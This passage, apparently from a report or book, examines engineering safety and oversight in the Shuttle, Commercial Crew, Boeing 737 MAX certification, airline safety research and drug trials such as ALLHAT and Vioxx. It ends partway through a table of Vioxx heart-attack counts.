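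Some of this expense was unavoidable, because making plutonium always creates radioactive waste. But the government produced waste for decades without a working way to dispose of most of it. The department didn't start turning some of the tank waste into glass for permanent disposal until 2025, about 80 years after Hanford began making plutonium. The same year, it tested a cheaper treatment by mixing about 2,000 gallons of the less radioactive waste into a concrete-like grout.

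## Crewed spaceflight at NASA and its contractors

The Space Shuttle was a government programme in which the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) owned the vehicles, chose the missions and decided when to launch. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two crews of seven, on *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. Since 2020, NASA has bought flights to the International Space Station from SpaceX, a private company that has not lost anyone. Boeing, which NASA hired at the same time for the same job, has flown astronauts only once, and its capsule returned to Earth uncrewed.

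NASA's crewed spaceflight programs combine government and private work, so they don't allow a simple comparison between the two. Contractors employed about 15,700 of the 17,500 people who worked on the Shuttle in 2002, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). SpaceX and Boeing work for NASA under its safety requirements.

### Seal damage before Challenger

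Morton Thiokol, a private company, made the Shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. On 28 January 1986, the seals in one joint failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA had overlooked a pattern of gas damage in the booster joints. Engineers had found damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards. A likely cause was a leak test for which technicians had doubled the air pressure. The test sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. The head of quality assurance at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said the data "jumps off the page" once someone assembles it.

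NASA had few people working on Shuttle safety. It had declared the Shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights, and expected routine flights to need less safety work. Marshall's safety and quality staff shrank as the number of flights grew, and they reported to the official in charge of developing the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer oversaw safety with a staff of 20, one of whom spent 25% of their time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another 10%. After a rule change in 1983, Marshall no longer had to report most flight safety problems to the Shuttle's programme managers in Houston.

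The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the O-rings. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, recounts that company executives and Marshall managers rejected the engineers' calls for a delay. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference. The Thiokol engineers had also weakened their case by concentrating on flights with damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of about 20 warmer ones. *Challenger* launched at 36°F. The engineers could have made this comparison quickly with data they already had.

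Thiokol was a private firm, but its managers still overruled the engineers who warned of the danger. The commission concluded that the managers did so to accommodate NASA, a major customer.

### Vaughan's account of how damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the launch decision and in 1996 published *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which describes a pattern she called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers would find damage to a booster joint that the design did not allow, study it, and conclude that the joint still had some margin. Managers would then approve further flights with that much damage. When the next flight came back safely, engineers treated its damage as normal and compared later damage with it instead of with the original design.

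Hot gas had eroded one O-ring by about a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal until the erosion was about three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, objected that the designers had intended no erosion, so any erosion meant that they did not understand the joint.

In April 1985, a ring in a related joint eroded by 0.171 inches, although engineers had predicted at most 0.070. Marshall formally barred the next six flights from launching until the problem was dealt with, but waived the restriction for each one. It did not tell senior Shuttle managers elsewhere that the restriction existed.

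Vaughan found that waivers were an ordinary procedure and that the engineers themselves had repeatedly certified the joint as an acceptable risk. In her account, schedule pressure mattered mainly because it affected how much proof people demanded before they would stop a flight. Many people read this record as evidence that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule, and Vaughan had started from a similar suspicion.

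Stiffer penalties may deter managers who knowingly gamble, but they will do little if managers sincerely believe the vehicle is safe. In that case, an agency needs independent researchers who keep comparing the vehicle with its original requirements. Vaughan's explanation fits the years of gradual acceptance well, but it fits the final night less well because the engineers were by then openly asking for a delay.

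### Budget cuts before Columbia

Competition with the Soviet Union brought NASA money during the race to the Moon in the 1960s, when its budget reached almost 4% of federal spending. The Rogers Commission later praised the thoroughness of NASA's safety procedures in those years. Racing was also dangerous, and three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. Once the Cold War ended, NASA could no longer get budget increases, but it kept nearly all its projects.

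At the time, the Shuttle competed for money mainly with the Space Station. From 1994, the White House made NASA pay for station overruns out of its human spaceflight budget, in which the Shuttle was the only other large item. NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the station in 1997 alone. Over about a decade, the Shuttle budget lost some 40% of its purchasing power, and the workforce shrank by a similar proportion.

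| People working on the Shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |

Spending on Shuttle upgrades fell from $454.5 million in 1994 to $175.2 million in 1999. Officials saw little point in improving a Shuttle they kept expecting to replace, much as the Pentagon had waited for new nuclear weapons instead of repairing old ones. The planned replacement date slipped from 2006 to 2012 and then to 2015 or later.

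In 1996, NASA also contracted a single company, United Space Alliance, to run much of the Shuttle's operations. The company, a joint venture of two aerospace firms, had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, and it kept 35% of any cost savings. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, had written to President Clinton in 1995 that the planned cuts would end the practice of separate government and contractor teams checking each other's work.

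The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that merging the contracts had by itself made the Shuttle more dangerous, though it thought the new arrangement hindered communication. A 1994 review had called the early budget cuts a "healthy tightening up". The board said there was no straightforward answer to whether tight budgets had threatened safety, but it concluded that by 2003 the programme was operating too close to too many margins.

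### Foam loss and Columbia

Insulating foam had been falling off the Shuttle's fuel tank since the first flight, although the design rules forbade it. On 16 January 2003, a large piece broke off a ramp near the front of the tank and struck *Columbia*'s left wing. On 1 February, as the Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas got into the wing and destroyed the vehicle.

The board found that six earlier flights had lost foam from the same ramp, and that NASA had missed two of those losses. Six harmless losses are weak evidence of safety, because by the formula for clean records the chance of disaster from each further loss could still be as high as 39%. Managers took past success as a reason to keep flying. After the sixth loss, in October 2002, they let two more missions go ahead before engineers were due to explain the cause. A headquarters safety report put the chance of avoiding another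 such loss at 99%, but the board estimated that about one flight in ten had lost foam from that ramp.

Managers also had a deadline. The White House had put NASA on a kind of probation over the station's costs, and NASA had promised to launch an important station component by 19 February 2004. Pausing to study the foam would have put that date at risk.

While *Columbia* was in orbit, managers declined to request pictures of its wing, although some engineers wanted them. Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer program that its developers had checked only against debris about 1/400 the size of the foam that hit the wing. After the accident, researchers working for the investigation board fired a piece of foam at a wing panel, and it punched a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have done that experiment years earlier. Vaughan advised the board, which adopted much of her explanation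 of *Challenger*.

### The Commercial Crew programme

After the Shuttle's last flight in 2011, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian spacecraft. In 2014, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry them, choosing two different spacecraft so that a problem with one would not leave it without transport. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) gives the contract values as $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX.

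The contracts had fixed prices. Under NASA's older contracts, the government covered a company's costs and added a fee, so it paid for delays and extra tests. Under a fixed price, the company pays for them. The company has a reason to get the design right the first time, because a failed flight is expensive, but every optional test also adds to its costs.

NASA kept control of the safety requirements, including a limit of 1 in 270 on the estimated chance of losing the crew on a station mission. The companies designed, tested and owned their spacecraft, and could sell flights to other customers. NASA's engineers reviewed the companies' hazard analyses and test results before deciding whether astronauts could fly.

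### SpaceX after the 2019 explosion

SpaceX sent its Crew Dragon capsule to the International Space Station without a crew in March 2019. On 20 April, the same capsule exploded on a test stand in Florida as engineers prepared to fire its emergency escape engines, but nobody was hurt.

SpaceX investigated with NASA's participation. Some of the oxidizer, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, had leaked through a valve into a tube meant for helium. When the system pressurized, the helium drove the oxidizer into a titanium valve at high speed, and the titanium caught fire. The engineers had not expected titanium to burn under those conditions, so they reproduced the reaction in tests in Texas. They replaced the valves with seals that stay completely closed until high pressure bursts them.

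In January 2020, SpaceX successfully tested the escape system during an uncrewed launch, and in May, about three years behind the original schedule, it carried its first two astronauts to the station. Because the failure happened on the ground and destroyed the capsule, SpaceX could hardly have flown again without explaining it, whereas Boeing's problems were easier to tolerate.

### Starliner's repeated thruster failures

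Boeing's Starliner capsule, launched without a crew in December 2019, failed to reach the International Space Station. A joint review by NASA and Boeing identified two software errors and an unexpected loss of communications. One error set the capsule's clock wrong by 11 hours and made the capsule burn too much fuel. The other could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide after they separated, but engineers corrected it during the flight. Boeing had tested the software in sections and not simulated the whole mission in one run.

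Some of Starliner's thrusters also failed on that flight and on a second uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA's investigators later found that tests before the first flight had shown the thrusters could get hotter than they were qualified to withstand, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. The investigators also found that inquiries after each flight often stopped before reaching the underlying cause. NASA accepted the risk of more failures and launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024.

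Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September 2024, and another thruster failed on the way down. Only one thruster was left to control the capsule in that direction, and if it had failed with people aboard, they would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after more than nine months on a mission planned for about a week.

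The investigators interviewed 66 people and identified three root causes. NASA had been too hands-off early in the programme to understand the spacecraft it was accepting. Boeing had not made sure that the thrusters would operate within their limits once installed in the spacecraft. NASA had also accepted more risk because it wanted two successful companies. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to prove Starliner unsafe, instead of Boeing having to prove it safe. The Rogers Commission had criticized the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986.

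The launch date kept slipping a little at a time. During 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the official date was less than six months away. A team that expects to launch within months probably finds it hard to begin a year of thruster research.

NASA released the findings in February 2026 and put the flight in its most serious category of mishap, which includes any that cost more than $2 million. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had flown twice on SpaceX's Crew Dragon and so was not a neutral judge of SpaceX and Boeing, but he blamed NASA's leadership at least as much as Boeing. Engineers still did not know the root cause of the thruster failures then, according to Aerospace America.

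Starliner's next flight will carry only cargo and will test changes meant to keep the thrusters cooler. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives its launch date as January 2027. Boeing will then redesign the thruster valves before astronauts fly again, which NASA hopes will happen in 2028, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026).

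### Comparing Crew Dragon's record with the Shuttle's

SpaceX launched its thirteenth regular crew for NASA on 1 October 2026 (NASA, 2026). Crew Dragon has now launched 21 times with people aboard, including the 2020 test flight and seven private missions. Twenty of those flights have been completed without a death, and the October crew is still at the station.

The rule of three puts the upper bound on Crew Dragon's loss rate at about 15%. Including more than a dozen flights by the cargo version of the capsule would lower that bound only to about 9%. The Shuttle's observed loss rate was 2 in 135, or 1.5%, and its true average rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. Crew Dragon could therefore be much safer or much more dangerous than the Shuttle. A vehicle with exactly the Shuttle's observed loss rate would have a 74% chance of completing 20 flights without a loss.

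The Shuttle had not lost a crew at this stage either. It completed 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident, and NASA later estimated that the risk of losing the crew on those early flights had been roughly one in ten per flight.

Crew Dragon would need about 200 clean flights for the upper bound on its fatal accident rate to fall to the Shuttle's observed rate, which would take more than another 50 years at its pace so far. Confirming the 1-in-270 requirement from flight records alone would take about 800 clean flights, so NASA has to rely on tests and calculations.

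Crew Dragon's design and mission are better reasons than the flight record to think it is safer than the Shuttle. It sits on top of its rocket, out of the way of falling debris, and can escape if the rocket fails, which the Shuttle could not do. Its mission is also easier, because the Shuttle carried satellites and large pieces of the space station as well as people, and some of the Shuttle's danger came from combining those tasks in one vehicle.

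### Why the two companies diverged

NASA's hands-off approach, the first root cause the investigators identified, cannot explain the difference between the two companies on its own, because NASA took that approach with both. It may explain why NASA missed Boeing's mistakes, but not why Boeing made more of them.

However, NASA did not watch SpaceX and Boeing equally closely. In 2020, Steve Stich, the programme's manager, said that NASA had spent more time on SpaceX's software because its methods were newer, and perhaps too little on Boeing's more traditional approach. Boeing's long experience with NASA may therefore have hurt the company by reducing NASA's scrutiny.

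SpaceX could also build on an earlier version of Dragon, which had carried cargo to the station since 2012 under another NASA contract. Its engineers could learn from some 20 flights before they risked a crew. SpaceX built its own thrusters, whereas Boeing bought Starliner's from another company, Aerojet Rocketdyne. Dividing the work between two companies made it easier for the people who understood the thrusters and those who understood the spacecraft to miss a problem that involved both.

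The two companies also had different commercial prospects. SpaceX could sell Crew Dragon flights to private customers, so a reliable capsule was worth more to it. Boeing could expect only a handful of NASA flights, and by 2025 it had lost more than $2 billion on the programme. With only two companies to compare, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most.

Having two companies both hurt and helped safety. NASA was too willing to fly Starliner because it wanted to keep Boeing in the programme. But because Crew Dragon was available, NASA could refuse to bring its astronauts home on a spacecraft it did not trust.

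### Public research that both companies used

Crew Dragon and Starliner both have blunt heat shields, which depend on research that the government paid for long before. In the early 1950s, H. Julian Allen, an engineer at the federal agency that later became NASA, worked out that a blunt spacecraft survives re-entry better than a pointed one. The blunt shape pushes a shock wave ahead of it, so most of the heat goes into the air instead of the vehicle. The work was secret at first, but the agency published it later in the decade.

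SpaceX made its heat shield from a lightweight material that NASA's Ames Research Center had invented for space probes and that NASA engineers helped the company adapt. Boeing gave Starliner a shape close to that of the Apollo capsules, which NASA had studied in wind tunnels and in flight. Neither company would have had much reason to pay for such basic research in the 1950s, when there was no market for carrying astronauts and a rival could have copied the results.

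The Starliner investigation added less to this shared knowledge. NASA removed material from the published report, including many details of the thruster failures and helium leaks, to protect Boeing's proprietary information. The Columbia board, which investigated a government-owned vehicle, had published its foam tests in detail.

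## The Boeing 737 MAX and public research on air safety

Private aircraft makers and airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become far safer than spaceflight, with much help from public research and regulation. But in 2018 and 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. Boeing had rushed the plane's design to keep up with its European rival, Airbus. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had let Boeing employees do most of the approval work.

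### Updating an old design

The fullest account of the plane's development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's emails and test records.

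In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, saying new engines would make it up to 15% more fuel-efficient. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that Boeing would probably design a new small plane instead of putting new engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August, Boeing had launched an updated 737, the MAX.

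Updating the 737 was quicker and cheaper than developing a new plane. It also suited airlines that already flew the 737, because Boeing intended their pilots to switch after a short computer course, without simulator training. In December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

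Boeing therefore had a reason to avoid any change that pilots would need to practise. In 2013, an engineer suggested adding a computer-based check on airspeed, which Boeing's newer 787 already had. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because pilots might then need simulator training.

### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX's larger engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when its angle to the oncoming air was too high. The plane had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

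Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. In a fleet that makes a million flights a year, software that relies on one sensor would wrongly push the nose down about ten times a year. If the software acted only when both sensors agreed, and they failed independently, this would happen about once in 10,000 years. Ice or a maintenance error could affect both sensors, so the real benefit would be smaller, but the plane already had a second sensor.

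Boeing had also promised airlines an alert that would warn pilots when the sensors disagreed. In August 2017, the company discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX planes. It planned to fix the problem in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

### What Boeing's tests showed

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. One pilot's slow response is limited evidence, but Boeing could have repeated the test cheaply with ordinary airline pilots. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

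At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a change that let MCAS move the plane's tail further at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the change and the request. Boeing didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

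Some Boeing engineers had noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS, and colleagues discounted similar concerns after a test flight in June 2016. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the change in March 2016, he didn't know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it.

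In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him the following year.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a plane belonging to Lion Air, a private Indonesian airline. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the controls that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not report that they had cut the power. The next day, a different crew took off in the same plane, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The plane crashed after 13 minutes, killing 189 people.

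Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). They also concluded that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a repair, MAX planes could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Fifteen crashes over 30 years averages one every two years, so officials may have thought a delay of a few months carried little risk.

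On 10 March 2019, a similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines plane six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. Ethiopian Airlines is state-owned, and American pilots had praised its training, so private ownership of the airlines cannot explain the crashes.

### Delegated certification

The FAA must approve a new airliner's design before US airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years, it has delegated part of this work to manufacturers' employees, who know the aircraft well and supplement the FAA's limited staff. Other countries' regulators do the same. Under a system the FAA established in 2005, a manufacturer has a unit of employees who act for the FAA but remain on the company's payroll.

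In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 approval tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had meant to stay directly involved with new or safety-critical designs, but neither it nor Boeing classified MCAS as safety-critical.

At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the 2012 simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

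FAA staff also had doubts about their agency. In a draft survey from 2020, 49% of respondents expected safety concerns to go unaddressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. Giving government engineers more of the approval work would therefore have helped only if their managers had backed them.

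### Boeing since the crashes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. A law passed the next month requires manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems to the FAA. The law also requires the FAA to check manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of the related safety assessments.

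In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Federal investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 planes a month.

By July 2026, the FAA had raised the cap to 47 and decided to let Boeing resume issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished MAX and 787 needs before delivery. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks and reached similar findings.

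The weekly turns were a sensible test of Boeing's final inspections, although employees may have been more careful because they knew the FAA was comparing the results. But the flaw in MCAS was in its design, so even a perfect inspection of each finished plane would not have caught it. The test cannot show whether Boeing's employees now tell the FAA about hazards they find during design.

### The long fall in accident rates

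US airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1950s. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) estimated that the accident rate at large US airlines fell by about 7% a year between 1957 and 1986, after allowing for differences in their operations. At that pace, the rate halves about every ten years. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights.

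Airlines and manufacturers contributed better training and more reliable aircraft, but they also used research that no single company had much reason to fund. A government laboratory system founded in 1915, which later became part of NASA, tested wings, engines and ways to prevent icing in flight.

NASA's work on wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can force a plane into the ground, shows how companies used this research. Wind shear brought down an airliner at Dallas in 1985, killing more than 130 people. In the early 1990s, NASA and the FAA flew a Boeing 737 into storms to test instruments that could detect wind shear ahead of the plane. Private firms built the equipment, and airlines began using it in 1994. The FAA now considers wind shear virtually eliminated as a cause of accidents, though better pilot training and weather warnings also helped.

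### Independent investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board, independent of the FAA since 1975, investigates US airline accidents. It cannot issue rules or fines, but it can publicly criticize both the FAA and companies. Courts cannot use its conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in claims for damages, which helps keep its work separate from disputes over who should pay.

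The board's independence mattered after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The board reported that records from the same airport showed 85 cases in a little over three years in which a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close. The FAA, the public body that runs American air traffic control, already had access to the data but had failed to act on the warnings in it.

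### Confidential incident reports

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain ridge near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the country had no system for warning other airlines. American nuclear operators also lacked a national system for warning each other before the Three Mile Island accident.

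The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, then warn the FAA and the industry about hazards.

To encourage reporting, the FAA also normally waives fines and licence suspensions for pilots who file within ten days of unintentionally breaking a rule. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found to have broken a rule in the previous five years.

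NASA's reporting system has received well over a million reports, but nobody can use them to calculate how common a hazard is. Pilots choose what to report, and they have the strongest reason to file when they fear that the FAA has noticed a mistake. The reports are more useful for discovering that a problem exists than for measuring whether it is getting worse.

### The joint safety team

After several crashes in 1996, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). The FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it. *Safer Skies*, published by the pilots' union ALPA, describes how joint groups analysed types of accident, such as runway collisions, and other groups worked to put remedies into practice. Airlines adopted the remedies voluntarily.

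Risk fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than the goal. NHTSA (2016), a document from the US road safety agency, credits CAST with the whole decline, but the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work.

The FAA's version is more plausible. If accidents had kept falling at the 7% a year that Rose estimated for earlier decades, the rate would have dropped by about 51% over ten years without CAST. The two figures measure slightly different things, and a few large crashes can greatly change the risk of death. The programme also began after an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway. The decline was still faster than the earlier trend, which is consistent with a substantial effect from CAST. However, there is no good comparison group, because every large US airline could use CAST's findings.

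### Profits and accidents

Rose studied whether airlines have more accidents after less profitable years. Using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, she compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She controlled for flight length, experience, international routes and Alaska's difficult flying conditions.

A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate about 7% lower, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This result could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07). It could also reflect good management, which might make an airline both profitable and safe. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own record in other years and found a stronger relationship. The figures below are based on those estimates.

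| Average size of airline | Change in accident rate with a margin 7.6 points higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 departures a year | −19% | −30% to −7% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | −13% | −21% to −4% |
| Over 225,000 | −5% | −13% to +3% |

The pattern suggests that low profits matter most at smaller airlines, perhaps because they find it harder to borrow or because the FAA watches large ones more closely. But the estimates in her main comparison were too imprecise to show that the effect differed by size. She also had no data on maintenance or training budgets, so she could not show that airlines had cut them.

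She found a stronger relationship in reports of less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Among small airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reports, but among large airlines, the more profitable ones reported more incidents. These data are less reliable than accident records because a careful airline may report more of its problems.

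BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's later analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Managers who are just short of a target may be most tempted to cut a little from safety. Rose modeled risk as steadily rising or falling with profits, so that model couldn't have detected this pattern.

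### Deregulation

In 1978, Congress began to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over fares and routes, while the FAA kept its power over safety. In a review of research on the change, Rose describes the fear that airlines, which had competed on service when they could not compete on price, might cut safety as well once they could cut fares.

In her 1990 study, Rose found that accident risk did not rise after deregulation as critics had feared. This does not prove that competition is harmless, because technology was improving at the same time. Rose says her results on profits support neither side of the deregulation debate. They suggest that regulators should give particular attention to small airlines that are losing money.

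### Why Boeing's incentives were not enough

Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes. Passengers can switch to a competitor, insurers can raise premiums, and the crew are on board. The FAA's rules also limit how far a struggling airline can cut costs. The economist Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, and attributes this to market failures that leave little difference between mainstream carriers. This probably makes cooperation easier, because an airline that shares a warning is not giving away a selling point.

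Boeing had a strong financial incentive too. By January 2020, the MAX crisis had cost it nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest discount it might have owed Southwest. On those two sums alone, simulator training would have been worth the cost if it reduced the chance of such a loss by just over two percentage points. But managers did not think the risk was that large, and the chief project engineer lacked basic facts he needed to estimate it, so higher penalties would probably not have changed their decisions.

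Before the first crash, Boeing did not disclose enough about MCAS to anyone outside the company who could delay the plane. Airlines couldn't ask for a safer version of the system because Boeing had not explained it to them. The FAA could have demanded one, but it had not seen the simulator result. NASA's reporting system could not help during development because airline pilots were not yet flying the MAX.

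Ignorance explains the second crash less well than the first. By December 2018, the FAA knew about MCAS and had estimated how many people it might kill. The agency said it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX. As with Starliner, the burden of proof fell on the people worried about safety.

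## Who tests medicines for harm and who publishes the results

Drug companies, like aircraft makers, do most of the testing of their own products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, sets the standard of evidence. It has traditionally expected a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective in at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. The company designs and pays for the trials, often hires hospitals and contract firms to run them, and gives the FDA the data. FDA staff then analyze the data themselves instead of relying on the company's summary.

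This arrangement avoids one of the usual reasons firms spend too little on safety research. A company cannot sell a drug without trials, and a competitor with a different drug has to run its own. But companies only have to do the research that approval requires. They rarely have to compare a new drug with a cheaper one, and their trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 5,000, a company that tests it on 3,000 people has a 55% chance of seeing no deaths from it. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that the earlier trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

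### A public comparison of blood-pressure drugs

In the early 1990s, doctors could treat high blood pressure with old, cheap diuretics or with several newer, more expensive kinds of drug. The newer drugs lowered blood pressure, but nobody knew whether they prevented more heart attacks than diuretics did. Their makers had little reason to find out, because the drugs already sold well and might lose the comparison. A company that made an off-patent diuretic could not have recovered the cost of a huge trial, because other manufacturers of the same pill would have shared the extra sales.

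The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, sponsored a trial called ALLHAT to compare a diuretic with three newer drugs. Pfizer, which sold two of the newer drugs, contributed some of the money, and manufacturers donated pills. *Risk of hospitalized and non-hospitalized gastrointestinal bleeding in ALLHAT trial participants* reports that doctors at 623 centres enrolled 42,418 people aged 55 or older between 1994 and 1998. The doctors assigned each person at random to one of the four drugs and followed most of them for an average of 4.9 years.

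About 11.5% of patients on the diuretic had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease within six years, almost the same as on the newer drugs amlodipine (11.3%) and lisinopril (11.4%). But heart failure was more common on amlodipine (10.2%) than on the diuretic (7.7%), according to *Timeline of History of Hypertension Treatment*. Strokes were also slightly more common on lisinopril than on the diuretic, which may be partly because blood pressure fell less in the lisinopril group. Doctors had been prescribing the third newer drug, doxazosin, for years, but the researchers stopped giving it to patients early because it led to more cardiovascular problems, especially heart failure.

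ALLHAT's results became a major part of the US treatment guidelines published in 2003, according to *Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality*.

### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

Merck, an American drug company, began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was gentler. In a trial called VIGOR, about 4,000 arthritis patients took Vioxx and another 4,000 took naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach damage, but the patients who took it had more heart attacks. A later Merck trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo instead of another painkiller.

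| Trial | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks in comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, data behind the 2000 article | 17 | 4 (naproxen) |
| VIGOR, including omitted cases | 20 | 4 (naproxen) |
| APPROVe, 2004 | 21 | 9 (placebo) |

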